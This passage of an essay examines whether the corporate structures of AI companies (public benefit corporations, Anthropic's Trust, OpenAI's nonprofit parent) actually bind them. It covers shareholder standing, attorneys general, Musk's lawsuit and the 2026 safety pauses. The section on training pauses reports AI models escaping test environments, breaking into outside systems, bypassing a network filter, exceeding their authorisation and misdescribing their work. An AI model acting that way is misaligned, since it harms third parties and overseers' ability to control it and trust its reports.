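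Musk defended the difference between xAI and OpenAI by saying that there was nothing wrong with running a business for profit but "you just can't steal a charity". The distinction has some force, because Musk had given OpenAI $38 million when it was a charity, whereas nothing in the records suggests that xAI took donations or held charitable property when it gave up its benefit-corporation status.

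Musk's other complaint is more relevant to xAI's own conduct. Reuters' *Elon Musk testifies at trial that OpenAI's nonprofit status gave it 'halo'* reports his testimony that OpenAI relied on its nonprofit status to reassure the public while the for-profit side took over. He told the jury that a company could not have it both ways. In the same lawsuit, xAI had for at least six months described itself as a benefit corporation when it no longer was one.

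## Who outside the company can enforce the mission

xAI's exit met no resistance partly because few people had any legal right to object. To take a company to court over its mission, a person needs standing, the right to bring that particular claim. They also need a reason to pay for the lawsuit, because most of the benefit of winning would go to other people.

### What a shareholder needs in order to sue

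Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC board's duty to balance the three interests only if they own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach either minimum.

According to Open Casebook, Delaware sets no such minimum for conventional corporations, so a shareholder with a stake of any size can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. The minimum therefore makes it harder for a PBC's shareholders to enforce the additional duty that comes with PBC status.

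Melanie Rieback, the entrepreneur who warned of impact washing at OpenAI, blamed this obstacle on Delaware's 2020 amendments, but the threshold is older. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) already contained the 2% and $2 million figures, but applied them only to derivative suits. The amendments extended them to every type of action, so a shareholder can no longer avoid the minimum by suing in their own name. This made the law less friendly to shareholders, as Rieback said, but the change was smaller than she suggested.

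For a company as large as Anthropic, the rule for listed companies makes the required stake much smaller. The offer price valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal, so a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. The alternative of $2 million is less than a ten-thousandth of that. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97. The table shows how many shares a group would need at that price, at the offer price and if the price fell by half.

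| Share price | Shares worth $2 million | Investors needed if each owns 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | 24,097 | 241 |
| $97 (first-day close) | 20,619 | 207 |
| $48.50 (half the first-day close) | 41,238 | 413 |

Someone with 100 shares, worth $9,700 at the first-day close, would have to find 206 others with the same holding. That is feasible for an organised campaign but not for a single small investor. A fall in the share price also makes the threshold harder to meet, because it depends on the shares' value on the day the suit begins. If a safety scandal halved the price, a group that had barely qualified the week before would need twice as many shares.

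OpenAI's shareholders do not yet have the $2 million option, because the company is private. At its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth about $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own more than that, and a few other very large investors may too. An employee with $10 million of stock could not sue over the balancing duty unless much larger shareholders joined the suit. If OpenAI lists its shares, the same employee could sue alone.

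### What the courts have done so far

A shareholder who meets the threshold can sue, but section 365(b) protects the board's decision if it was informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would approve it.

Section 365(c) largely prevents a plaintiff from using directors' stock ownership to show that they were not disinterested, even if the directors stood to gain from putting profit first. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balancing decision, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. Dario Amodei was due to hold about 237 million Anthropic shares after the offering, worth about $23 billion at the first-day close. Under this rule, a shareholder could not use that stake alone to deny him the protection when he votes on whether to release a model.

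CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that judges have had very few cases in which to develop PBC law, and that the online marketplace Etsy cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not converting to a PBC in 2017.

The *Drakes Landing* ruling of July 2026 shows how hard these suits are even for plaintiffs with a good financial reason to bring them. The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends to international students. According to the National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value*, its lenders could convert their debt into shares at roughly $2.25 each, compared with a valuation of $15.50 a share in 2021. The other shareholders therefore faced heavy dilution without having had a vote.

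The plaintiffs still lost before trial. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs*, they conceded that the members of the board's special committee were independent, so they had to show that the committee was uninformed or that the deal wasted corporate assets. The committee had hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser and had looked for other offers, and the plaintiffs did not allege enough to overcome this.

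A shareholder complaining about safety would have to overcome the same protection, probably with less evidence, because dilution appears in a company's accounts but an outsider seldom knows what a board read before it approved a model. A careful company could also protect itself by following the MPower committee's example. If the directors commission a safety report, discuss it and record their reasons, they will have strong evidence that they were informed, whatever they then decide.

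The court thought that judges might apply a stricter test, which it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", when directors approve a change of control. Under that test, a judge would ask whether the board's balancing was reasonable. The court did not decide whether the test applied, because the statutory protection settled the case. Even if a later court adopts it, the test would be more useful to shareholders challenging a sale of the company than to those challenging a product launch.

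### Why a shareholder would bother

A shareholder who wins might not receive any money, because damages in a derivative suit go to the company. Section 365(c) also lets a company protect directors without a conflict of interest from paying damages for a failure to balance, unless the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder's most realistic aim would be a court order stopping a decision or making the board reconsider it.

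Such an order could also make the plaintiff poorer. If a group with $2 million of Anthropic shares won a delay that lowered the share price by 5%, its members would lose $100,000 on paper, plus any legal costs they had to pay. Most investors have no reason to bring such a suit.

Some shareholders might sue to enforce the mission even if doing so lowered the value of their shares. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would suffer if one company's AI damaged the wider economy, so it could rationally accept a loss on that company to protect the others. A campaign group might sue for reasons unrelated to money, and its supporters could pool their shares. Employees with enough stock could also sue, and they would know more than other plaintiffs about how the company makes safety decisions, but they would be suing their employer.

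Section 367 keeps Delaware's other conditions for derivative suits, including the rule in section 327 that a plaintiff must generally have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. Campaigners who wanted to be able to challenge a dangerous launch would therefore have to buy shares before the company decided on it.

### Customers, staff and the public

The people a mission is supposed to benefit cannot enforce it unless they also own shares, because directors owe them no duty under section 365(b). Anthropic's directors must weigh humanity's interests, for example, but a member of the public who owns no shares cannot sue them for failing to do so.

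Customers, staff and bystanders keep whatever rights other laws give them. Gioino reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Families in such cases could bring similar claims against a conventional company with no public benefit charter. They seek redress for particular injuries, not a court order making the board put safety ahead of growth, and they can sue only after the harm has happened.

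A serious argument for this exclusion is that almost anyone could claim an interest in a mission to benefit humanity. If they could all sue, a board might face one lawsuit for releasing a medical model too early and another for withholding it from patients. Competitors could sue to slow a rival down, and judges would have to decide which AI research serves humanity best.

The argument is weaker as a reason for letting only shareholders sue, because a legislature could give standing to a public official or a named organisation without giving it to everyone. Companies designing a trust can similarly give chosen outsiders the right to enforce it, though Anthropic's trust agreement gives that right only to the company and certain stockholders.

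### Reports that the company writes about itself

Outsiders who cannot sue might still put pressure on a company if they knew how it was performing. Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. It must contain:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects;
- the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress;
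- factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company met its objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

The board sets the targets, chooses how to measure them and judges the results. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone audit it. CNA notes that some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that examines companies' social and environmental practices, but this is voluntary.

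How useful such a report is depends on how easily the mission can be measured. The insurer Lemonade, a listed PBC, describes charitable giving as a core feature of its products, and a reader can check how much it gave away. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, promises to improve access to eye care, which is also fairly easy to measure. There is no agreed measure of whether a company develops advanced AI responsibly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who doubts that the industry would even choose good questions, told the Associated Press (in a report carried by Boston 25 News) that people in "the Silicon Valley bubble" really believe they are working for humanity's good and may not know how to measure public benefit.

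OpenAI's stated purpose is especially easy to satisfy. According to CNA, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives it the mission of making AGI good for everyone, and names "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" as one way of doing so. A company that sells AI will do AI research anyway, so OpenAI can report progress on that part of its mission by running its business as usual.

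Shareholders may find the reporting duty easier to enforce than the balancing duty. Section 367 requires a minimum shareholding only for suits over the balancing requirement in section 365(a), and the reporting duty is in section 366. On the statute's wording, someone with a single share could therefore ask a court to order a company to produce an overdue statement. The court's task would also be much simpler, because it would only have to decide whether the company had sent the statement. But the suit could only force the company to produce the statement, and the board would still decide what to measure in it.

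Requiring publication does not solve the problem if nobody checks compliance. Nevada required xAI to post its annual report online, and the company apparently ignored the rule without consequences. Delaware's rule is weaker as written, but Anthropic published a report in October 2026 anyway. A company about to go public has a commercial reason to appear open, and that may have influenced Anthropic more than the statute did.

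### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Charities have no shareholders to oversee them, so US states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general had a say in the 2025 restructuring. They could have challenged it in court, and OpenAI accepted conditions to avoid that. The conditions and accompanying company documents preserve the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors, require a second Foundation-only director, and give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of governance changes. They also cover safety, and Gioino reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions.

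OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated 28 October 2025, adds a stricter rule than Delaware's balancing duty. On safety and security issues, the board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. In the earlier example, a board must decide whether to spend three months on more tests and forgo $200 million in revenue. Anthropic's directors may weigh that revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not consider it if the question is one of safety.

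This rule gives an enforcer something much more definite to look for. A board minute showing that the directors discussed lost revenue before overruling the safety staff would be evidence of a breach. In an ordinary PBC, the same minute would help the directors by showing that they had considered the shareholders. But OpenAI's board can avoid the rule by treating a launch as a commercial matter. It can also argue, as the company has before, that the mission itself requires revenue.

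The agreements could change. Jesse Fried suggested to Gioino that OpenAI might ask for modifications to ease an IPO, and added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". The officials who accepted these conditions, or their successors, could presumably accept different ones. The conditions are still harder to remove than an ordinary charter provision, because somebody outside the company has to consent.

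If OpenAI broke its commitments, an attorney general could use the general power to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. That power suits a case in which the Foundation sells its control too cheaply, because a court can put a value on what the charity lost. It is much less suited to a rushed model release, because people would have been using the model for months by the time officials had learned of the launch, hired experts and persuaded a judge. The Foundation's own committee could act sooner, but its members are not outsiders.

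Both attorneys general also have reasons to act and reasons not to. Voters elect them, and the public would blame them if a charity they supervise helped cause a disaster. But California benefits from having OpenAI's headquarters, Delaware relies heavily on incorporation fees, and each office has many other cases. Still, their record with OpenAI is better than any other outside enforcer's, since the company dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talking to them.

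Neither official has comparable authority over Anthropic, which has no parent charity. An attorney general can sue Anthropic for breaking the laws that apply to every company, but the mission in its charter gives the state no additional claim.

### Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk tried to do as a donor what the attorneys general had chosen not to do. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a money-making business, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves in the process. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

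He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. No other outsider has come close to obtaining such remedies. If he had won them all, a single donor would have undone a restructuring that the company's board, its investors and two attorneys general had accepted.

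The case ended on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that nine advisory jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for less than two hours. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

The law gave Musk three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The first two dates match a lawsuit filed in August 2024. The third date probably applies to the claim against Microsoft, since it falls exactly three years before Musk's amended complaint of November 2024. The jury found that any harm to Musk occurred before these dates.

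Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023. OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier because he had been close to the company in its first years. This answer was more persuasive because in early 2018 Musk had proposed running OpenAI himself, either by owning most of a new for-profit arm or by making the organisation part of Tesla. His co-founders had refused.

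Neither the judge nor the jury decided the main questions about the mission: whether OpenAI had made its donors a binding promise, whether its for-profit arm or its deal with Microsoft had broken one, and whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. Musk maintained that the defendants had stolen a charity. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit entity and that it had created value for the nonprofit. The court did not need to resolve this disagreement to reach its verdict.

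Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His company xAI took a separate case against OpenAI to that court over the summer, but it is about trade secrets and has nothing to do with the charitable mission.

Time limits on lawsuits make a mission especially hard to enforce because companies tend to drift from their purpose gradually. Suppose a donor gives money to a charity in 2016. The charity creates a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, takes on a large corporate partner the same year and accepts much more of the partner's money in 2023. In 2019 the donor has little to complain about, since the charity is still in control and investors' returns are limited. By the time the change is obvious, the decisive step may have happened too long ago for the donor to sue.

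Musk could afford a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft, which most donors could not. As the owner of a competing AI company, he also had a commercial reason to want OpenAI's restructuring undone. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival's legal claim can be right even if its motives are bad, and competitors may be the only private parties with enough money to test a mission in court. But a rival will choose the claims that damage its opponent most, which may not be the ones that matter most to the public.

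Donors could not enforce the mission at Anthropic. The company raised its money by selling shares, so its backers have the rights of investors rather than charitable donors.

### Promises in a prospectus

Investors can also sue under securities law, whether or not the company is a PBC, if it sells them shares with a prospectus that contains false or misleading statements about important facts. They do not need $2 million of stock to do so, because section 367's ownership requirement applies only to suits over the balancing duty.

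Mission statements are a poor basis for such a claim because US courts generally treat vague expressions of good intent as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. Google's 2004 IPO prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". As Boston 25 News notes, the motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

Anthropic's prospectus is more specific than Google's motto, but it also contains more warnings. Besides the disclaimer about achieving its purpose, the company admits, according to the Los Angeles Times, that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that its efforts to reduce them may fail. CNA reports a further warning that the board may not favour shareholders when the three interests conflict. An investor who later complained that the company had been too cautious, or not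 cautious enough, would have to explain why one of these warnings didn't cover the complaint.

Statements about governance are easier to test, though a company can hedge them too. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic writes that the Trust "is intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". This describes an aim, so it would be harder to prove false than a flat assertion. But if the company sold shares knowing that a trustee secretly owned a large stake in it, or that a private contract obliged the Trust to elect management's candidates, investors could argue that the statement had misled them about something important. Securities law could therefore punish some forms of governance-washing, especially false claims about who holds power.

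The main limitation of securities-fraud suits is that they compensate investors for financial losses. Suppose Anthropic quietly abandoned a safety practice it had stated as fact, released a profitable model early and saw its shares rise from $97 to $130. Its shareholders would have no losses to recover, however much danger the company had created for everyone else. If the same decision led to an accident and the shares fell to $60, shareholders would have a strong reason to sue, but only after the harm had occurred.

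The Securities and Exchange Commission also does not vouch for the mission when it lets an offering go ahead. The same cover carries the standard notice that the commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

### Which forms have a real enforcer

A nonprofit parent comes closest to having an outside enforcer with both the power and a reason to act. The attorneys general can challenge what happens to the charity's assets and control, and protecting the charity is part of their job. They have the most influence when a company wants to change its structure, because it then needs them not to object. They have much less influence over the everyday decisions that determine whether a model is safe.

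A listed PBC has plenty of potential enforcers, since thousands of investors could each hold $2 million of Anthropic's stock. But the duty isn't strict enough for them to enforce, and they have no financial reason to enforce it. In a private PBC, the 2% rule also excludes nearly everyone except the large investors, whom the mission is partly meant to restrain.

Anthropic's Trust has a better reason to act than most shareholders, because its trustees have a duty to hold the company to its mission. But under the wording of section 367, it probably could not sue the directors over the balancing duty by itself. It owns a single Class T share, which it cannot sell and which carries no economic rights, so its stake appears to be far below both 2% of the shares and $2 million in market value. Its main power is to replace the directors it elects. If the founders' directors ignored the public benefit,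 the Trust would need allies with ordinary shares to sue them.

A company can make its mission easier to enforce under existing law. Under section 366(c), its charter or bylaws can require a yearly report, its publication and third-party certification. Under section 365(c), its charter can provide that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty, which would expose directors to personal liability. However, a shareholder who thought the board had delayed a product for too long could use the same provision against the directors.

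## Whether the structures have changed what the companies did

An AI company can make an expensive decision for the sake of safety even if its structure constrains nothing, because its executives may want to. An expensive safety decision therefore counts in favour of a mission-bound structure only if the body that the structure created made it, forced it or credibly threatened to. At OpenAI that body is the nonprofit's board or its safety committee, and at Anthropic it is the Trust or the directors the Trust elects.

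Suppose a chief executive cancels a launch that would have earned $200 million. The Trust's directors made the decision if they outvoted him, and forced it if they threatened to fire him unless he cancelled. He might also have cancelled because he expected them to block the launch, and an email in which he said so would be good evidence of a credible threat. But if he cancelled because engineers had found the model deleting customers' files, the structure didn't cause the decision, even if the trustees welcomed it.

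The test is strict, so it will miss some real influence. It also measures only whether a body had power. The directors of Ben & Jerry's would have passed it in 2021, when they ended a licence over Unilever's objections, but they still failed to achieve what they wanted.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The decision put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. TIME reported that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

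This is the clearest case so far of a structure changing what a company did. OpenAI's nonprofit board made the decision itself, at enormous cost and against the wishes of the people with money at stake.

It is less clear that the board's decision to dismiss its chief executive had much to do with the mission. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Boards of ordinary companies also dismiss chief executives for that reason.

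Defenders of the old structure can answer that directors learn much of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they can't believe him, they can't judge whether the company's models are safe. That is a good reason to dismiss a chief executive, and the directors of any company might have it, but OpenAI's structure gave its directors more freedom to act on it when investors stood to lose billions.

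Critics put more weight on the reversal of Altman's dismissal, because the directors had all the votes they needed and still lost to people who had no vote. The reversal probably also made the threat of dismissal less effective, since Altman had good reason after November 2023 to doubt that he would stay dismissed. But coming close to losing his job for good might have made him more careful with his next board, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

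### The Trust's appointments

Anthropic's Trust has been slow to use its main power, the right to elect directors. It chose its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024, six months before it became entitled to elect a third director and so a majority of the board.

In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, thanked them for their part in "appointing board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings". He named no third director, although the Trust was already entitled to one. Chris Liddell joined the board in February. The announcement didn't say who had chosen him, but loops concluded by elimination that it must have been the Trust. If he was its third director, the seat had been empty for about fifteen months.

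Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still vacant in early October, when the Trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, short of a majority. The vacancy overlapped with most of the preparation for the IPO, during which Anthropic's lawyers added the special share that gives the founders a majority of general votes. A fourth Trust director might have voted for or against that share. It is unconfirmed whether the Trust has since filled the seat.

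The rule gave the Trust a majority, but for long periods the Trust did not take it up, which critics can fairly call a mild case of policy–practice decoupling. Even loops, who is not hostile to the arrangement, thought the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, though these would explain a few months better than fifteen. They need someone who understands the company, can stand up to its founders and has no competing interest. The last condition excludes more people each time Anthropic enters a new market. A poor choice could also do more harm than a vacancy.

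The Trust has also had vacancies in its own membership. Paul Christiano left before he joined the US government in April 2024, and his seat was still empty at the end of May. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October 2026, so the Trust had four of its intended five members. The other three were Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

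The remaining vacancy is more troubling. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When he joined, he planned to return to Stanford University that summer.

A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to antagonise its executives. There is no public evidence that Cuéllar held back for this reason, and he gave up his place on the Trust when he took the job. But a rule that bars trustees from holding a financial interest while they serve still leaves them the prospect of acquiring one afterwards. A waiting period of two or three years between the posts would reduce the problem.

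Under the attribution test, the appointments show that the Trust acts, but not that it has ever made Anthropic give anything up. Many ordinary boards would be glad to have the head of a large drug company or Hastings, who is now Anthropic's lead independent director.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's directors would get to vote on releasing a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker asked Kevin Frazier, director of an AI law programme at the University of Texas, who would have the final say. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board.

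### The safety pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

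Here the company gave up a commitment that might have become very expensive, so the episode cannot count in the structure's favour unless the Trust softened the change. It also matters whether the trustees had a chance to object. Anthropic says the Trust advises its board and leadership on how to mitigate the risks of advanced AI, which clearly includes advising on the company's best-known safety promise. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic consulted the trustees about removing that promise, and they do not appear to have objected in public.

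Their silence has several possible explanations, with very different implications:

- If Anthropic did not ask them, the Trust had no part in one of the company's most important safety decisions.
- If they agreed with the change, the Trust may have worked as intended, and critics should direct their complaint at the trustees' judgment. The trustees could have had a serious reason to agree, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival.
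- If they objected in private and lost, their advice had little force, and they chose not to back it up by replacing directors.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the date it consulted the trustees and a summary of their advice. At least two Trust-elected directors, Kreps and Hastings, were on the board at the time. If the board voted on the change, their votes would show whether the directors the Trust chose differed from the founders on a question where safety required giving something up.

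*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay critical of Anthropic, calls the company's policy "the mast it untied". The phrase refers to Homer's Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to withdraw its own promise.

The essay argues that most ways of restraining a company do not include the power to delay its next training run. Regulators can withdraw a licence and researchers can resign in protest, but neither amounts to telling the company to wait. The essay allows that a board could do that if it were accountable for something other than the share price. Anthropic created the Trust to give itself such a board, so the Trust's part in the February decision would be unusually good evidence of whether the design works.

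Defenders can reply that the pledge was part of a company policy, not the corporate structure. The Trust's duty is to see that the company balances its different interests responsibly, and trustees can do that without defending every sentence of a policy. This distinction is reasonable, but it narrows what the structure protects. The Trust may never have had a duty to keep Anthropic's safety promises in place, even if outsiders relied on it to do so.

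Anthropic has since kept to its new position. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic will accept external evaluators inside the company, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department

Anthropic did accept a large risk in another dispute that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted the company to remove guardrails from its AI. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation that marks a supplier as a danger to national security. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in northern California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

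Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute, and investors valued it at $965 billion that May. But the attribution test depends on the harm the company could expect when it made its decision. Anthropic could not have known that it would win in court, and by refusing the Defense Department it risked losing government business and making an enemy of the administration, so the expected harm was substantial.

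There is much less evidence about who made the decision to refuse. Dario Amodei later listed the clash among the choices that he said showed Anthropic's commitment, but it is unconfirmed whether the trustees or their directors took part. They could have contributed something useful, since Fontaine works in national security. If the Trust's directors had insisted on refusing when management wanted to compromise, the episode would be the best evidence yet for Anthropic's structure.

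Defenders can credit the public benefit corporation form instead, since section 365(b) would have helped protect the directors if a shareholder had sued over lost military revenue. That protection may have made the decision more comfortable, but the form was probably not necessary, because a conventional board could have argued that giving in would drive away customers and staff.

Critics of the corporate structure can accept that Anthropic's leaders refused on principle and still doubt that the Trust had anything to do with it. The refusal may even strengthen their case when they compare it with the dropped pledge. In the same year, the same founders accepted a serious risk by refusing and removed a potentially serious burden by dropping the pledge. The company had a public benefit charter and a Trust both times, so those facts alone cannot explain the difference. The founders' own judgment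 could explain it, and so could an intervention by the trustees in only one of the two cases, though there is no public evidence of one.

### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had for two weeks paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

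A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any work in which the models use tools.

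Anthropic had similar problems. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models.

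These faults are dangerous, but they also make a product worse. A business that asks an agent to reorganise one folder does not want it to change three others and then describe the work inaccurately, so even a software company with no public mission would have reason to hold such a model back.

The cost is also hard to estimate. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, which was awkward timing. But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, so OpenAI had plenty to sell without GPT-6.1. The training pauses may have been more expensive, since idle time matters a great deal to a company racing its rivals, but OpenAI has not said how much they cost.

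OpenAI has a body that could have forced these decisions. Under the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, the decision starts with management. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

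The committee's part in the pauses and in the decision on GPT-6.1 is undocumented. CBS News attributes the explanation to Jain, an employee, and does not mention the committee. This is only weak evidence that the committee was not involved, because companies often let a manager announce a board's decision. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says it is very hard to know how well a company governs itself when the law requires it to disclose so little.

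Defenders can argue that managers may withdraw a doubtful model because they know the committee could veto it. The committee's authority is also more definite than a right to elect directors, because it applies to the release itself. Christiano joined the Foundation's board the same September and observes the company's board without a vote, so at least one more sceptic could ask questions.

Critics can answer that OpenAI had enough other reasons to be careful. Its models had just attacked another company, and officials and researchers were calling for stronger oversight. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of large customers. The pauses also began before Christiano arrived.

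The critics' explanation is simpler, but the evidence does not rule out the defenders' account. OpenAI could improve that evidence, without revealing anything about its models, by having the committee publish each year how many releases it reviewed, delayed and stopped. A report of no vetoes would still be ambiguous, but a single veto against management's wishes would pass the attribution test.

### Meta's delay

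Meta has no mission-bound form, and the Future of Life Institute lists it as a for-profit company. In September 2026, its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta too had delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Zuckerberg had a reason to mention the delay, since an example of one company restraining itself supported his suggestion that the industry did not need to slow down together. The model may also have been late for other reasons. But OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from their announcements too, so anyone who discounts Meta's explanation should be equally careful with theirs.

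The comparison makes it hard to credit the form for a delay because a delay is good evidence of a constraint only if an unconstrained company would probably not have made it. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that a company's structure binds it. A company with a binding structure would delay a visibly flawed model 85% of the time, and a company without one would do so 80% of the time, since it also fears lawsuits and angry customers. If the company then delays such a model, the observer's confidence should become:

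P(binding | delay) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.515

The delay raised the observer's confidence by only one and a half percentage points. A decision that conventional companies hardly ever make would be far more informative. If bound companies made it 10% of the time and conventional companies 1%, seeing it once would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 91%.

These percentages are invented, but they help explain why the attempt to dismiss Altman is better evidence than all the pauses of 2026 together. Few conventional boards would have risked so much of their investors' money. The pauses are weaker evidence because many companies would stop using a system that had just broken into somebody else's computers.

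One example from Meta does not prove that mission-bound forms make no difference. Companies with these forms might delay releases for longer, or delay them over dangers that would not hurt the company itself. To find out, researchers would need to know how long each company waited, how much revenue it gave up and how serious the suspected danger was. They would also need cases in which companies noticed a danger and released the model anyway, but companies have little reason to publicise those cases.

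The comparison suggests that founders' voting control could also explain much of the companies' caution. Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, and Anthropic's founders hold most of the company's general votes. Whatever purpose is in the charter, founders in that position can delay a product or release it without fearing that shareholders will replace them.

### Influence that would leave little trace

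Defenders expect the Trust to work mainly through the quiet influence of the directors it chooses. Suppose one of those directors asks how a new model behaves when it lacks permission to finish a task. The staff run more experiments and discover a problem. The chief executive then postpones the launch, and the public hears only that the safety team found a problem.

In that story the structure changed the outcome, but to an outsider the episode appears to fail the attribution test, which cannot distinguish it from a case in which the staff found the fault on their own.

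Comparing Anthropic's behaviour before and after the Trust gained seats would not show whether the Trust changed it. The Trust's directors arrived while the company was growing very quickly and its models were becoming more capable. If Anthropic was more cautious in 2026 than in 2023, the cause might have been the new directors, the models' greater abilities or the break-ins during testing. Kreps's departure doesn't offer a clean comparison either, because the break-ins came to light while his seat was empty.

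Besides board minutes, useful evidence could include dated launch plans that changed after a director's question, or executives' sworn testimony about why they delayed a launch. Former trustees and directors could also describe what happened, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

Two trustees, Bahl and Robinson, left in January 2026. In statements Anthropic published, Bahl said she had been impressed by how seriously the company's leaders approached safety, and Robinson said their commitment had endured as the company grew. Neither described a decision that the Trust had changed. A farewell announcement is an unlikely place to describe one, so the omission is only weak evidence that there were none.

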